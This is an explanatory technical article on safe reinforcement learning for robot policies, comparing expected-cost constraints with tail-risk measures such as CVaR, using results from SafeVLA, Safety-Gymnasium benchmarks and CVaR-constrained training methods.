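# Training Robot Policies on Tail Risk and Judging Them by It

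## What does it mean to train on one measure of cost and be judged on another?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a program that chooses actions, by trial and error. A reward signal scores the results of the policy's actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate signal, the cost, which counts harm done. The usual aim is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost within a fixed limit. Someone deciding whether to let a robot into a kitchen may care more about its worst runs, which can be unsafe even when the average cost looks safe.

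### A household robot and its safety cost

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Safety-CHORES, a simulated benchmark for a mobile robot with a camera and an arm. The robot has to find an object somewhere in several rooms, such as an apple in a furnished flat, pick one up from a surface in front of it, or do both in turn. A scene is one layout of rooms, objects and starting positions, and a scene set is the finite collection of scenes used for training or testing. Zhang and colleagues drew on 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes. An episode, or rollout, is one complete run of the policy, from a starting state to termination or a time limit.

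The benchmark charges the robot for five kinds of trouble:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner;
- hitting an obstacle that the camera saw earlier but no longer shows;
- damaging fragile things near the target;
- toppling something precarious, such as a knife on a table's edge;
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

The benchmark assigns a cost of 1 to each violation. If a violation unfolds over several steps, the benchmark records the cost at the last one. The episode cost C is the undiscounted sum of these costs, so a robot that keeps bumping into the same door adds 1 to C each time.

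Cost means little without the task result, because a robot that never moves would incur no cost. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes one apple-finding episode under three ways of picking actions from the same frozen policy. Ordinary sampling failed the task at a cost of 23. A decoder designed for local robustness had the lowest cost, 3, but ended the run early. The paper's own decoder reached the apple at a cost of 11.

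The budget d is the largest acceptable value of the cost measure in use, and someone has to choose it. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of the cost that a policy fine-tuned only for task success settled at. For object-finding, that cost was about 11.6, so the budget was about 2.3. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses d = 25 for simulated robots whose episodes last up to 1,000 steps.

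The household robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) defines a VLA as a vision-language model pretrained on web data and then fine-tuned to output robot actions. The name dates from a model called RT-2. A VLA typically takes in camera images, a written instruction and, for manipulation, the state of the robot's own body. It outputs a short chunk of future actions, or in most navigation models a single step. Zhang and colleagues began with a model that had learned its tasks by imitation, then trained it with safe reinforcement learning for 15 to 25 million steps. The definitions of cost and budget apply equally to the much smaller networks that steer simulated point robots and walking machines, where researchers have done most of the work on tail risk.

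### Training on the mean

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. It specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and a cost for every step, a distribution over starting states, a time limit and the budget. For a robot that must work in many flats, the draw of a starting state includes the draw of a scene. Together with a policy, these ingredients determine a probability distribution over episodes, and so over the return R (the sum of task rewards in an episode) and the cost C. The problem is then to

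maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E denotes the mean over episodes. The condition on the right is the expected-cost constraint. Many papers, *SafeVLA* among them, write it with a discount factor that shrinks later costs. Where there are several kinds of harm, each can have a budget of its own, as in the formulation that *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, gives for VLAs.

Training algorithms rarely attack the constrained problem directly. Most turn it into a Lagrangian, which folds the constraint into the objective with a weight λ, the multiplier:

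max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[R] − λ(E[C] − d).

The inner minimum enforces the cost limit. If a policy's mean cost exceeds d, the bracket is positive and a large enough λ makes the whole expression arbitrarily low, so the policy cannot be the best choice. If the mean cost is below d, the bracket is negative, so the minimizing λ is zero and the expression equals the return.

In practice the algorithm alternates. *SGPC* (2026) sets out the steps for methods that learn from stored experience. Two networks called critics learn to predict future reward and future cost. The policy then shifts toward actions with a high predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost, and after that λ itself moves. In its simplest form the rule for λ is

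λ ← max(0, λ + η(C̄ − d)),

with C̄ the mean cost of recent episodes and η a small step size. With d = 25 and η = 0.01, a batch of episodes averaging 40 raises λ by 0.15, and a batch averaging 10 lowers it by the same amount, down to a floor of zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price of constraint violation. The adaptive price seems to be worth having: in Zhang and colleagues' comparison it gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same cost limit.

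The multiplier λ also lags behind the cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that this rule adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while cost is above d, and peaks only when cost has come back down to d. By then the penalty is too strong, so cost falls well below d, λ falls and the cycle starts again. Stooke and colleagues damped these swings by adding terms for the current violation and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and treats both older rules as special cases.

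All of these refinements affect how steadily training holds the mean cost at its budget, but the constraint is still on the mean. Tetteh and Fleming note that two policies with the same mean cost produce the same violation E[C] − d, and therefore the same push on λ, even if their costs are distributed differently across episodes. They add that with neural networks, the method does not guarantee that even the mean stays within budget. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) describe existing safety fine-tuning for VLAs as relying mainly on Lagrangian penalties on expected cumulative cost.

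### Measures of the tail

An evaluator interested in bad episodes can choose from three common measures. They come largely from finance, where C would be the loss on a portfolio. The first two need a tail fraction α, the share of costliest episodes to look at, so α = 0.1 means the worst 10%.

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest cost level that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed, or the smallest z for which P(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α. It marks where the tail begins but does not measure how high costs go beyond that point. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) observe in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that the largest losses can grow a great deal without changing VaR.

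Conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. If q(u) is the cost level at quantile u of the distribution, then

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

At α = 1 this is the mean, and as α shrinks toward zero it approaches the third measure, the maximum, which is the cost of the worst possible episode.

The integral is awkward to optimize, because the tail's starting point moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this:

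CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[(C − ν)₊] / α },

where (C − ν)₊ is the amount by which C exceeds ν, or zero if it does not. To see why this works, raise ν slightly. The first term grows at rate 1 and the second shrinks at rate P(C > ν)/α. The two balance when a fraction α of episodes costs more than ν, which is to say when ν equals VaR. At that point the expression is VaR plus the average excess of the worst episodes over VaR, and that sum is their average cost. The formula thus delivers CVaR without anyone having to know VaR beforehand. It is also convex in ν, so a search cannot get trapped in a false minimum, and it contains only an ordinary expectation, which samples can approximate. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, note that it holds even when the cost distribution has jumps. Safety costs, being counts, always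 have them.

The basic estimator sorts the costs of n recorded episodes and averages the largest αn. Tetteh and Fleming run each trained policy for 100 episodes, average the ten costliest, and call the policy tail-safe when that average is at most d. This average uses only ten episodes while the mean uses all 100, so it is usually noisier. When αn is not a whole number, one episode counts partially. Sarykalin and colleagues give an example with six equally likely losses and a tail fraction of 5/12. The tail holds two and a half losses, so CVaR weights the worst two at 2/5 each and the third worst at 1/5.

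Authors use α for either the tail fraction or the confidence level, which causes confusion. Tetteh and Fleming, and Mulumudi and colleagues, use it for the tail fraction. Sarykalin and colleagues use it for the confidence level, so their α of 0.9 corresponds to a tail fraction of 0.1. Rockafellar and Uryasev write β for the confidence level and use α for the threshold ν. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, define α as a confidence level and divide by 1 − α, but describe CVaR as the average of the "worst-case α-fraction of losses". The safest guide is the factor in front of the expectation, where 1/α means α is a tail fraction and 1/(1 − α) means it is a confidence level. From here on, α is the tail fraction.

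### Ninety free episodes and ten costly ones

Tetteh and Fleming use a small example to show how much the measures can differ. Out of 100 episodes, 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100 each, and the budget is 25. The mean is 1,000/100 = 10, well within budget. The variance is 0.1 × 100² − 10² = 900, so the standard deviation is 30. The ten worst episodes average 100, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is four times the budget. The policy satisfies the expected-cost constraint but is not tail-safe.

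The table sets this policy beside two others, invented for comparison.

| Costs over 100 episodes | Mean | Standard deviation | VaR (α = 0.1) | CVaR (α = 0.1) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 at 0, 10 at 100 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| all at 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 98 at 0, 2 at 100 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

The policies in the top two rows have the same mean cost, so the Lagrangian update lowers λ for both, which pushes the policy to take more risk for more reward. VaR ranks the harmless policy as worse than the one with ten costly episodes. It scores the harmless policy at 10 and the other at 0, because the definition allows 10% of episodes to lie beyond the cut-off and exactly 10% do. The policy in the bottom row is tail-safe even though two of its episodes cost four times the budget. An evaluator who cannot tolerate any such episode needs to use the maximum episode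 cost instead of CVaR.

Whether the 90/10 policy passes also depends on α. For any α of at least 0.1, its CVaR is 10/α, which is 50 at α = 0.2 and 25 at α = 0.4, where the policy just passes. A reader who mistook α = 0.1 for a confidence level would average the worst 90 episodes, get about 11, and conclude that the policy is safe.

CVaR is never smaller than the mean, so a policy that keeps CVaR within a given budget also meets the expected-cost constraint at that budget. A limit on expected cost constrains CVaR only weakly. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can account for at most all of the cost, so CVaR at α = 0.1 can be at most ten times the mean. A policy with a mean cost of 25 may therefore average as much as 250 in its worst tenth of episodes.

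This gap raises two questions. The first is whether it is unfair to hold a policy trained on average cost to a tail standard. The developer of the 90/10 policy can say that the policy did what it was trained to do, and that a tail test marks it down for missing a target nobody gave it. But Yang, Simão and colleagues warned in *WCSAC* that constraining expected cost without considering the tail can be hazardous, and the owner of a wrecked kitchen has little interest in which objective the developer chose. An obvious remedy is to train on the evaluator's own measure, and the second question is whether doing so makes a policy overfit its training scenes. With α = 0.1, CVaR averages only the costliest tenth of episodes, so a policy trained on a finite set of scenes might learn the quirks of the few layouts that cost it most without becoming more careful in general. Its CVaR would then look good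 on those scenes, and on any test that reused them, but poor in a flat it had never entered.

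## How costly are the worst episodes of policies trained on expected cost?

A policy can satisfy an expected-cost constraint and still have some very costly episodes, but its mean cost puts an upper limit on its CVaR. Measurements show how close actual policies come to that limit.

### The ceiling

Line up all episodes from cheapest to costliest and draw their costs as a curve q(u), with u running from 0 to 1. The area under the whole curve is the mean. CVaR is the area under its last stretch, from 1 − α to 1, divided by α. Because no episode has a negative cost, the last stretch cannot hold more area than the whole curve:

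α × CVaR = ∫ q(u) du over [1 − α, 1] ≤ ∫ q(u) du over [0, 1] = E[C],

and so

CVaR ≤ E[C] / α.

The two sides are equal when every episode outside the worst fraction α has zero cost. The 90/10 policy meets this condition, with a mean of 10 and a CVaR of 100.

The inequality also gives a way to guarantee tail safety without measuring the tail. If the mean cost is at most αd, CVaR is at most d. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, the mean must be at most 2.5, a tenth of the budget. No looser limit on the mean is enough by itself. For example, a policy that costs 30 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the others has a mean of only 3, but its CVaR is 30, which exceeds the budget.

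The same inequality holds for recorded episodes, so dividing the estimated CVaR by the sample mean shows how concentrated the cost is. The ratio is 1 when every episode costs the same, 4 when the worst tenth accounts for 40% of the total cost, and 10 when it accounts for all of it.

### Five algorithms on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured both quantities for five standard algorithms that constrain mean cost. Their three tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. In PointGoal1, a simple point robot must reach a goal on a floor with hazards. PointGoal2 has more hazards, and in PointButton1 the robot must press buttons. At each step, the cost rises by 1 for each kind of violation, so a robot can use up the budget of 25 in a small part of an episode.

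SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add the multiplier λ to three widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. At each update, CPO (constrained policy optimization) picks the best small policy change that keeps the predicted mean cost within the limit. FOCOPS solves a similar problem with less computation. Every test episode had a new layout, and the policies acted without random noise. Tetteh and Fleming averaged the results over training runs. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

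| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR (α = 0.1) | CVaR / mean | Mean cost of the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 2.4 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 2.3 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 2.6 | 43 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 4.2 | 36 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 7.3 | 6 |
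| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 4.0 | 58 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 8.9 | 6 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 2.9 | 68 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 4.5 | 49 |

None of these results is tail-safe. CVaR ranges from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

In eight of the nine rows, the policy also exceeds its limit on mean cost, so most of the table is not evidence that a policy can meet a mean constraint and still have a bad tail. SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 averages 48, nearly twice its limit, and would still average 40 without the worst tenth of its episodes. Training failed to enforce the constraint on this policy, and an ordinary report of mean cost would have shown that.

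CPO on PointGoal1 did meet the constraint, with a mean of 19. Its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, more than SAC-Lagrangian's, while the rest averaged about 6. This split is close to that of the invented 90/10 policy, and it can't be seen from the mean alone. But CPO's return was 2.9, against about 25 for the three best policies, so it was hardly doing the task. The robot may have dawdled in open space most of the time and occasionally come to rest inside a hazard, where every further step adds to the cost, but this is a guess, since the averages do not show what the robot did.

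The survey's direct evidence of a policy that is safe on average and unsafe in the tail comes from three runs of one algorithm on one task. The figure of 18.2 times the budget comes from a single run of SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2 that had a mean cost of 51 and almost no return, so it does not describe a policy with an acceptable mean. The worst tenth of episodes accounts for 89% of that run's cost. The other 90 episodes averaged about 6 each, well within the budget, so the tail alone pushed the mean over it.

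The three policies with high returns have the lowest ratios of CVaR to mean cost, between 2.3 and 2.6. If training could scale down all of SAC-Lagrangian's PointGoal1 costs by the same factor until the mean was 25, CVaR would be about 60, still more than twice the budget. For CVaR to meet the budget, the mean would have to be about 10, or about 3.4 if the cost distribution were shaped like CPO's.

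### The household robot

Zhang and colleagues also trained their robot on expected cost, in simulated homes, but they report much better results in the tail. In an early version of their paper, they state their aim as zero cost in every episode. They judged that reinforcement learning could not solve this directly, so they constrained the mean cost instead.

The way the simulator detects violations affects which episodes have a high cost. Any contact with dangerous equipment counts as a violation. For fragile collections, the simulator groups objects that stand close together and records a violation if the robot touches and disturbs any of them. To find precarious objects, it gives each object a tiny push, checks whether it moves, and then puts everything back. It records a violation if the robot disturbs one of the objects that moved. Every violation counts the same, so the episodes with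 the most violations have the highest cost, even though they may not be the most harmful. For example, a robot that scrapes a door frame fifty times has a far higher cost than one that knocks a single knife off a table.

Most of the cost seems to come from repeated scraping. The comparison policy comes from FLaRe, an earlier method that fine-tunes the same kind of imitation-trained model for task success alone. The early version of the paper lists the robot's own collisions separately from disturbance to objects. Collisions make up 97% of FLaRe's cost in object-finding and 95% in fetching, where the robot has to find an object and then pick it up. On their project page, Zhang and colleagues describe a baseline robot that gets wedged in a corner of the entrance hallway while looking for a rolling pin and keeps hitting the furniture and walls.

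FLaRe's cost also set the budget. Zhang and colleagues tested on homes the robot had not seen in training, with at most 600 steps per episode. The last column below gives the ceiling, which is ten times the mean.

| Task | Test scenes | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Mean cost, FLaRe | Mean cost, SafeVLA | Highest possible CVaR (α = 0.1), SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 200 | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 | 18.5 |
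| Pick up an object | 171 | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Find and pick up | 172 | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 | 80.8 |

Mean cost fell sharply on every task, and success rose a little. Zhang and colleagues report a cost reduction of 83.58% in their abstract, which matches the fall in the sum of the three means, from 62.8 to 10.3. Fetching accounts for more than two thirds of the starting sum, so the reported reduction mostly reflects that task.

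Zhang and colleagues also plotted the distribution of episode costs, which few papers on robot safety do. They report that after constrained training, no test episode had a cost above 10, and the highest cost was 1/35 of FLaRe's highest. They do not name the task, but it is very unlikely to be fetching, which has a mean cost of 8.1 in the main comparison and 9.0 in another. With a maximum of 10 and a mean of 8.1, at most 38% of episodes could have a cost of 5 or less, whereas a count of mishaps would normally include many clean runs and a few bad ones. The correlation statistics published with the plots also imply roughly 190 episodes, more than the number of test scenes for fetching or for picking up. Object-finding, with 200 scenes and a mean cost of 1.9, is consistent with both the reported maximum and the number of episodes.

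If so, the tail in object-finding improved more than the mean did. The mean fell by a factor of 6.7 and the maximum by a factor of 35, though the maximum depends on a single episode and could easily differ in another 200. The tail may have improved more because FLaRe's highest-cost episodes were ones in which the robot got stuck, kept colliding and never reached its target. That would fit the plots, where FLaRe's success became less likely as cost rose, while the constrained policy's cost had no detectable relation to success.

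A separate test used situations in which the task was impossible or extremely hard. FLaRe's average cost there was 71.68, and the constrained policy's was 2.20. The test resembles a tail measure because it focuses on difficult cases, but it selects episodes by how hard the situation is, whereas CVaR selects the episodes where a policy's cost is highest. A policy could behave well in every impossible task and still do badly in an easy flat for an unrelated reason.

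This does not show that the household robot is tail-safe at its own budget. In object-finding, the budget is about 2.5 on the early version's figures, slightly above the final version's 2.3. The published costs show only that CVaR is between the mean of 1.9 and the reported cap of 10 per episode. In fetching, CVaR could be anywhere from 8 to 81. Zhang and colleagues did not report CVaR, and they list training on it as future work.

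### What newer robot policies train on and report

*SafeDojo* (2026) comes closer to training a vision-language-action policy on the tail. It trains the policy for a robot arm inside a world model, a network that predicts the video frames that would follow a proposed series of actions, so the arm breaks nothing during training. At each step, a second network estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle. The cost of an imagined episode is the average of these probabilities over its 16 riskiest steps. A multiplier pushes the mean cost over a group of 16 imagined episodes toward a limit of 0.2.

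This score measures the tail over steps within each episode, then takes an ordinary mean over episodes. Suppose nine episodes in ten score 0.1 and the tenth scores 1.0, meaning near-certain contact during at least 16 steps. The mean is 0.19, which is within the limit. The score also stops rising once 16 steps are as bad as they can be, so an arm that leans on an obstacle for 160 steps gets the same score as one that touches it for 16. At the chosen checkpoint, the mean score was 0.101. The paper cautions that this result does not show that the policy would satisfy a constraint on cumulative cost in deployment.

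For evaluation, *SafeDojo* uses five measures:

- the share of episodes that complete the task;
- the share that complete it without any collision, called safe success;
- the share without any collision, whether or not the task succeeds;
- the average number of steps in contact per episode;
- the average length of an episode.

On the benchmark's first level, where obstacles stand close to the target, safe success averaged 53.25%. A policy trained from the same starting model with Zhang and colleagues' method reached 45.00%. On a second level, with obstacles farther away but in the arm's path, the two rates were almost equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%.

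None of the five measures shows how bad the worst episodes were. Safe success counts a brush against a box and a long shove as the same failure, and the average number of contact steps can hide a few very bad episodes. The collision-free share and the average contact steps give more information about the tail together than either does alone. Let p be the share of episodes with any contact and m the average number of contact steps across all episodes. If p is at most α, all of the cost lies in the worst fraction α, and CVaR is exactly m/α. If p is larger, CVaR lies between m/p, the average over the episodes with contact, and m/α. On the first level, the trained policy completed 64.50% of tasks, and at least 11.25% of its episodes reached the goal with a collision on the way. Every episode in its worst tenth therefore involved contact, but the success rates don't show how long that contact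 lasted.

### When a lower mean brings a lower tail

The new CVaR is at most the new mean divided by α, so it must be lower than the old CVaR if the new mean is below α times the old CVaR. That threshold is the amount the worst episodes contributed to the old mean.

The more the cost is concentrated in the worst episodes, the smaller the drop in mean cost needed to guarantee a lower tail. For SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2, the worst tenth of episodes contributed 45.5 of a mean of 51, so any cut in the mean of more than 11% would lower the tail. For the same algorithm on PointGoal1, the worst tenth contributed 11.6 of 48, so the mean could drop by three quarters while those episodes stayed as costly as before. A lower tail may still be far from safe. Reducing the mean on PointGoal2 to 25 would guarantee only that the CVaR was at most 250.

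For the household robot, the published mean costs show that the constrained policy has a lower CVaR than FLaRe in picking up objects: at most 3.7, against at least 7.1, FLaRe's mean. In object-finding, the means alone don't show which policy has the lower CVaR. If the claim that no episode cost more than 10 refers to that task, however, the constrained policy's CVaR is at most 10, which is below FLaRe's mean of 12.4 and therefore below its CVaR. In fetching, the possible CVaR ranges overlap, and a lower tail for the constrained policy is likely but not proven.

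When the average cost does not by itself determine how costly the worst episodes are, the result depends on which costs the policy can remove with the least loss of reward. Training on the mean discourages costly episodes only in proportion to their cost, so an episode that costs 100 counts as much as a hundred episodes that cost 1 each. If removing small mishaps loses less reward than removing disasters, an algorithm can meet its budget by removing the mishaps and leaving the disasters. A robot wedged in a hallway gains nothing by continuing to hit the wall, so constrained training could remove much of FLaRe's cost, including in the tail, without lowering success. In the point robot's arena, hazards may lie on the way to the goal, and avoiding them can reduce reward. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraint on PointGoal1, return collapsed before the tail came within budget.

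A developer could still aim for the guarantee by holding the mean cost to αd, which would be about 0.25 for the household robot in object-finding. The early version of Zhang and colleagues' paper includes a trial with the budget set at 10% of FLaRe's cost instead of 20%. The mean cost fell from 1.85 to 1.16, but success also fell from 86.5% to 82.2%, about the same as for the policy with no safety training. To meet the guarantee, the mean cost would have to be nearly five times lower than 1.16.

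## How can training constrain the average cost of the worst episodes?

Holding the mean cost to αd guarantees a safe tail, but probably at a heavy price in task success. A less wasteful approach is to put CVaR itself into the constraint. With the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, it fits into the Lagrangian at the price of one extra variable, the threshold ν:

max over policies and ν, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[R] − λ(ν + E[(C − ν)₊]/α − d).

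The expression in brackets equals CVaR minus the budget when ν equals VaR, and no other ν makes it smaller. A badly chosen ν can therefore make the constraint too strict but not too lax. With ν = 0, the expression becomes E[C]/α − d, so the constraint again limits the mean cost to αd. It improves on that limit only through a better choice of ν.

### One round of training

The algorithm that Chow and colleagues developed repeats four steps:

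1. Run the current policy for N episodes and record the return and cost of each.
2. Move ν toward the current VaR. If more than a fraction α of the episodes cost at least ν, raise it. If fewer do, lower it.
3. Update the policy to make high-return episodes more likely and episodes that cost more than ν less likely. The push against a costly episode is proportional to λ and to its excess over ν.
4. Raise λ if the estimated CVaR is above d. Otherwise lower it, but not below zero.

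Suppose N = 20, α = 0.1 and d = 25. Two episodes cost 90 and 50, one costs 30, and the other seventeen cost 10 each. The mean is 17, which is below d, so the expected-cost rule would lower λ. ν is 30, since two episodes, a tenth of the batch, cost more than that. The CVaR estimate is 30 + (60 + 20)/2 = 70, which is the average of 90 and 50. With a step size of 0.01, λ rises by 0.01 × (70 − 25) = 0.45.

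In the policy update, the episode that cost 90 exceeds ν by 60 and the one that cost 50 exceeds it by 20, so the first has three times the weight of the second. The other eighteen episodes have no weight in the safety term, but they still count toward the return. With ν = 0, the same batch would have given an estimate of 170 instead of 70.

Chow and colleagues prove that this loop converges to a locally optimal policy if the step sizes shrink at suitable rates. ν has to change fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so that ν has nearly converged for the current policy before the policy changes much. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and the local optimum may still be a poor one.

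Chow and Ghavamzadeh published an earlier version of the method in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014). In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014), Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived a gradient for CVaR as an objective and noted that standard penalty methods would extend it to constraints. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) applied policy gradients to both the objective and a CVaR constraint. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) adapted the loop to PPO. Its tail consists of the episodes with the lowest return, rather than those with the highest safety cost, and its tolerance shifts with recent returns.

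### Why only the worst episodes count

The policy update needs the gradient of CVaR with respect to the policy's parameters, meaning the direction in which a small change raises CVaR fastest. Let p(τ) be the probability that the policy produces episode τ. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so for any score f,

∇E[f(τ)] = E[f(τ) ∇log p(τ)].

The probability p(τ) of an episode τ is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its transitions and its actions. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so ∇log p(τ) is the sum over steps of ∇log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The algorithm can compute this sum, written g, without knowing how the environment works.

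Now let the score be (C − ν)₊/α, with ν at VaR. A small shift in ν does not change the formula's value there, because VaR is where the formula reaches its minimum, so the calculation can treat ν as fixed. This gives

∇CVaR = E[(C − ν)₊ g]/α,

and for N recorded episodes,

∇CVaR ≈ (1/αN) × the sum of (Cᵢ − ν)gᵢ over the episodes with Cᵢ > ν.

Only about αN episodes contribute. The update moves the policy against this direction, making the actions in the costliest episodes less likely.

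Tamar and colleagues reached the equivalent formula for low returns by differentiating the tail average directly. In an ordinary policy gradient, subtracting any constant from the score leaves the expected result unchanged, because g averages to zero over all episodes. But g generally does not average to zero over the tail alone, because changing the policy also moves episodes into and out of the tail. Subtracting VaR, and no other constant, corrects for this. Applying an ordinary policy gradient to the worst tenth of episodes would give the wrong direction even with unlimited data. Tamar and colleagues constructed a case in which the error is arbitrarily large.

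Their own estimate is also biased, because VaR is estimated from the same finite batch, but this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The noise is harder to remove. With α = 0.1, a batch of 100 episodes provides only about ten episodes for the safety gradient. If every episode of the household robot ran for 600 steps, the limit in its tests, a batch of 100 would take 60,000 steps. Its whole training run of 15 to 25 million steps would cover only 250 to 420 such batches. Tamar and colleagues reduced the noise by sampling more bad episodes and reweighting them to correct for it. This clearly improved results in their experiments, which trained a risk-averse Tetris player.

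Under a CVaR constraint, the policy should also take into account the cost accumulated so far. An episode's total cost carries no penalty up to ν, and each unit above ν carries a penalty of λ/α. If ν = 30, a robot that has accumulated a cost of 5 can scrape something again without exceeding ν, but a robot in the same spot with a cost of 30 cannot. Chow and colleagues therefore add a running tally to the state. It starts at ν and falls with each cost, and if it ends below zero, the shortfall determines the penalty. With the tally included, this becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that a critic can learn step by step. Many practical methods omit the tally to keep the policy simple, which may reduce performance.

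### Estimating the tail from the mean and spread

Most later methods replace the raw average of a few bad episodes with something less noisy. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, calculate CVaR from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, which every episode helps to estimate. If costs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

CVaR = μ + kσ, with k = 1.755 at α = 0.1.

TRC stands for trust region conditional value at risk. Like CPO, it limits each update to policies close to the current one, a range called the trust region. Choosing an update requires estimating the CVaR of a policy that has not yet run. Kim and Oh derive an upper bound on it from the current policy's data. The bound combines predictions of the new policy's mean cost and mean squared cost with a term that grows with the distance between the two policies. Including the distance term would make the updates very small,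 so the algorithm drops it and relies on the trust region to keep the error small. If no nearby policy appears to meet the constraint, the update lowers the estimated CVaR and ignores reward.

The constraint TRC enforces is therefore approximate, because it omits a term and assumes that costs follow a Gaussian distribution. Kim and Oh report that TRC met its constraints in all their experiments, including those on a real wheeled robot. Their later paper, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2022), adapts TRC to reuse stored experience. The CVaR-CPO algorithm avoids the Gaussian assumption by estimating CVaR from learned quantiles of the cost distribution.

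Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, also use the mean and standard deviation, but without assuming any shape. Cantelli's inequality states that for any distribution and any x > 0,

P(C − μ ≥ x) ≤ σ²/(σ² + x²).

Setting x = d − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most α gives, after rearrangement,

μ + σ√(1/α − 1) ≤ d.

At α = 0.1 the square root is 3, so the mean plus three standard deviations must stay within the budget. Tangri and Calliess set out to limit VaR, but that sum is also the highest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have, so a policy that meets the condition is tail-safe.

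The table applies both formulas to the three policies from the earlier example, at α = 0.1.

| Costs over 100 episodes | Mean | Standard deviation | CVaR | Gaussian formula | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 at 0, 10 at 100 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 63 | 100 |
| all at 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 98 at 0, 2 at 100 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 27 | 44 |

For the 90/10 policy, the Cantelli bound is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100. This equals the policy's CVaR, which is the highest possible for any distribution with the same mean and spread. The Gaussian formula gives only 63, which would still fail a budget of 25. But if the ten bad episodes cost 39 each, the Gaussian estimate would be 24.4 and the policy would pass despite a CVaR of 39. The Cantelli bound errs in the other direction, rejecting the policy in the bottom row even though its CVaR of 20 is within budget.

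The bound gets stricter as α shrinks. At α = 0.01 it requires a margin of almost ten standard deviations, compared with 2.7 under the Gaussian formula. Tangri and Calliess accept that the bound permits fewer policies in return for steadier estimates. They report that their algorithm, Canary, was the only one they tested that reliably kept VaR within the limit during training in every environment. They claim this stability only for dense costs, meaning costs that arise often. The restriction matters because if a policy has a costly episode only 2% of the time, about two-thirds of 20-episode batches will contain none, and in those batches the estimated mean and spread will both be zero.

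### Fitting a curve to the tail

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve to only the high costs. According to extreme value theory, the amounts by which a random quantity exceeds a very high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This distribution has two parameters, one for scale and one for how slowly the tail thins out.

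The EVO algorithm uses the mean cost as its threshold. It fits the curve to the costs above the mean, takes a high quantile of the excess, and requires the mean plus this quantile to be at most d. EVO also replays experience with extreme rewards or costs more often, so that rare events influence learning more. It adds reweighted data from earlier policies to have more extreme cases to fit.

EVO thus limits a form of VaR, which does not depend on how large the costs beyond the quantile are. EVO also uses the mean as its threshold, which is usually well inside the distribution, while the theory concerns thresholds far out in the tail. The Pareto curve did fit the tail better than a Gaussian in Gao and colleagues' cost data, but it would fit the 90/10 policy poorly, because every excess over the mean there is exactly 90.

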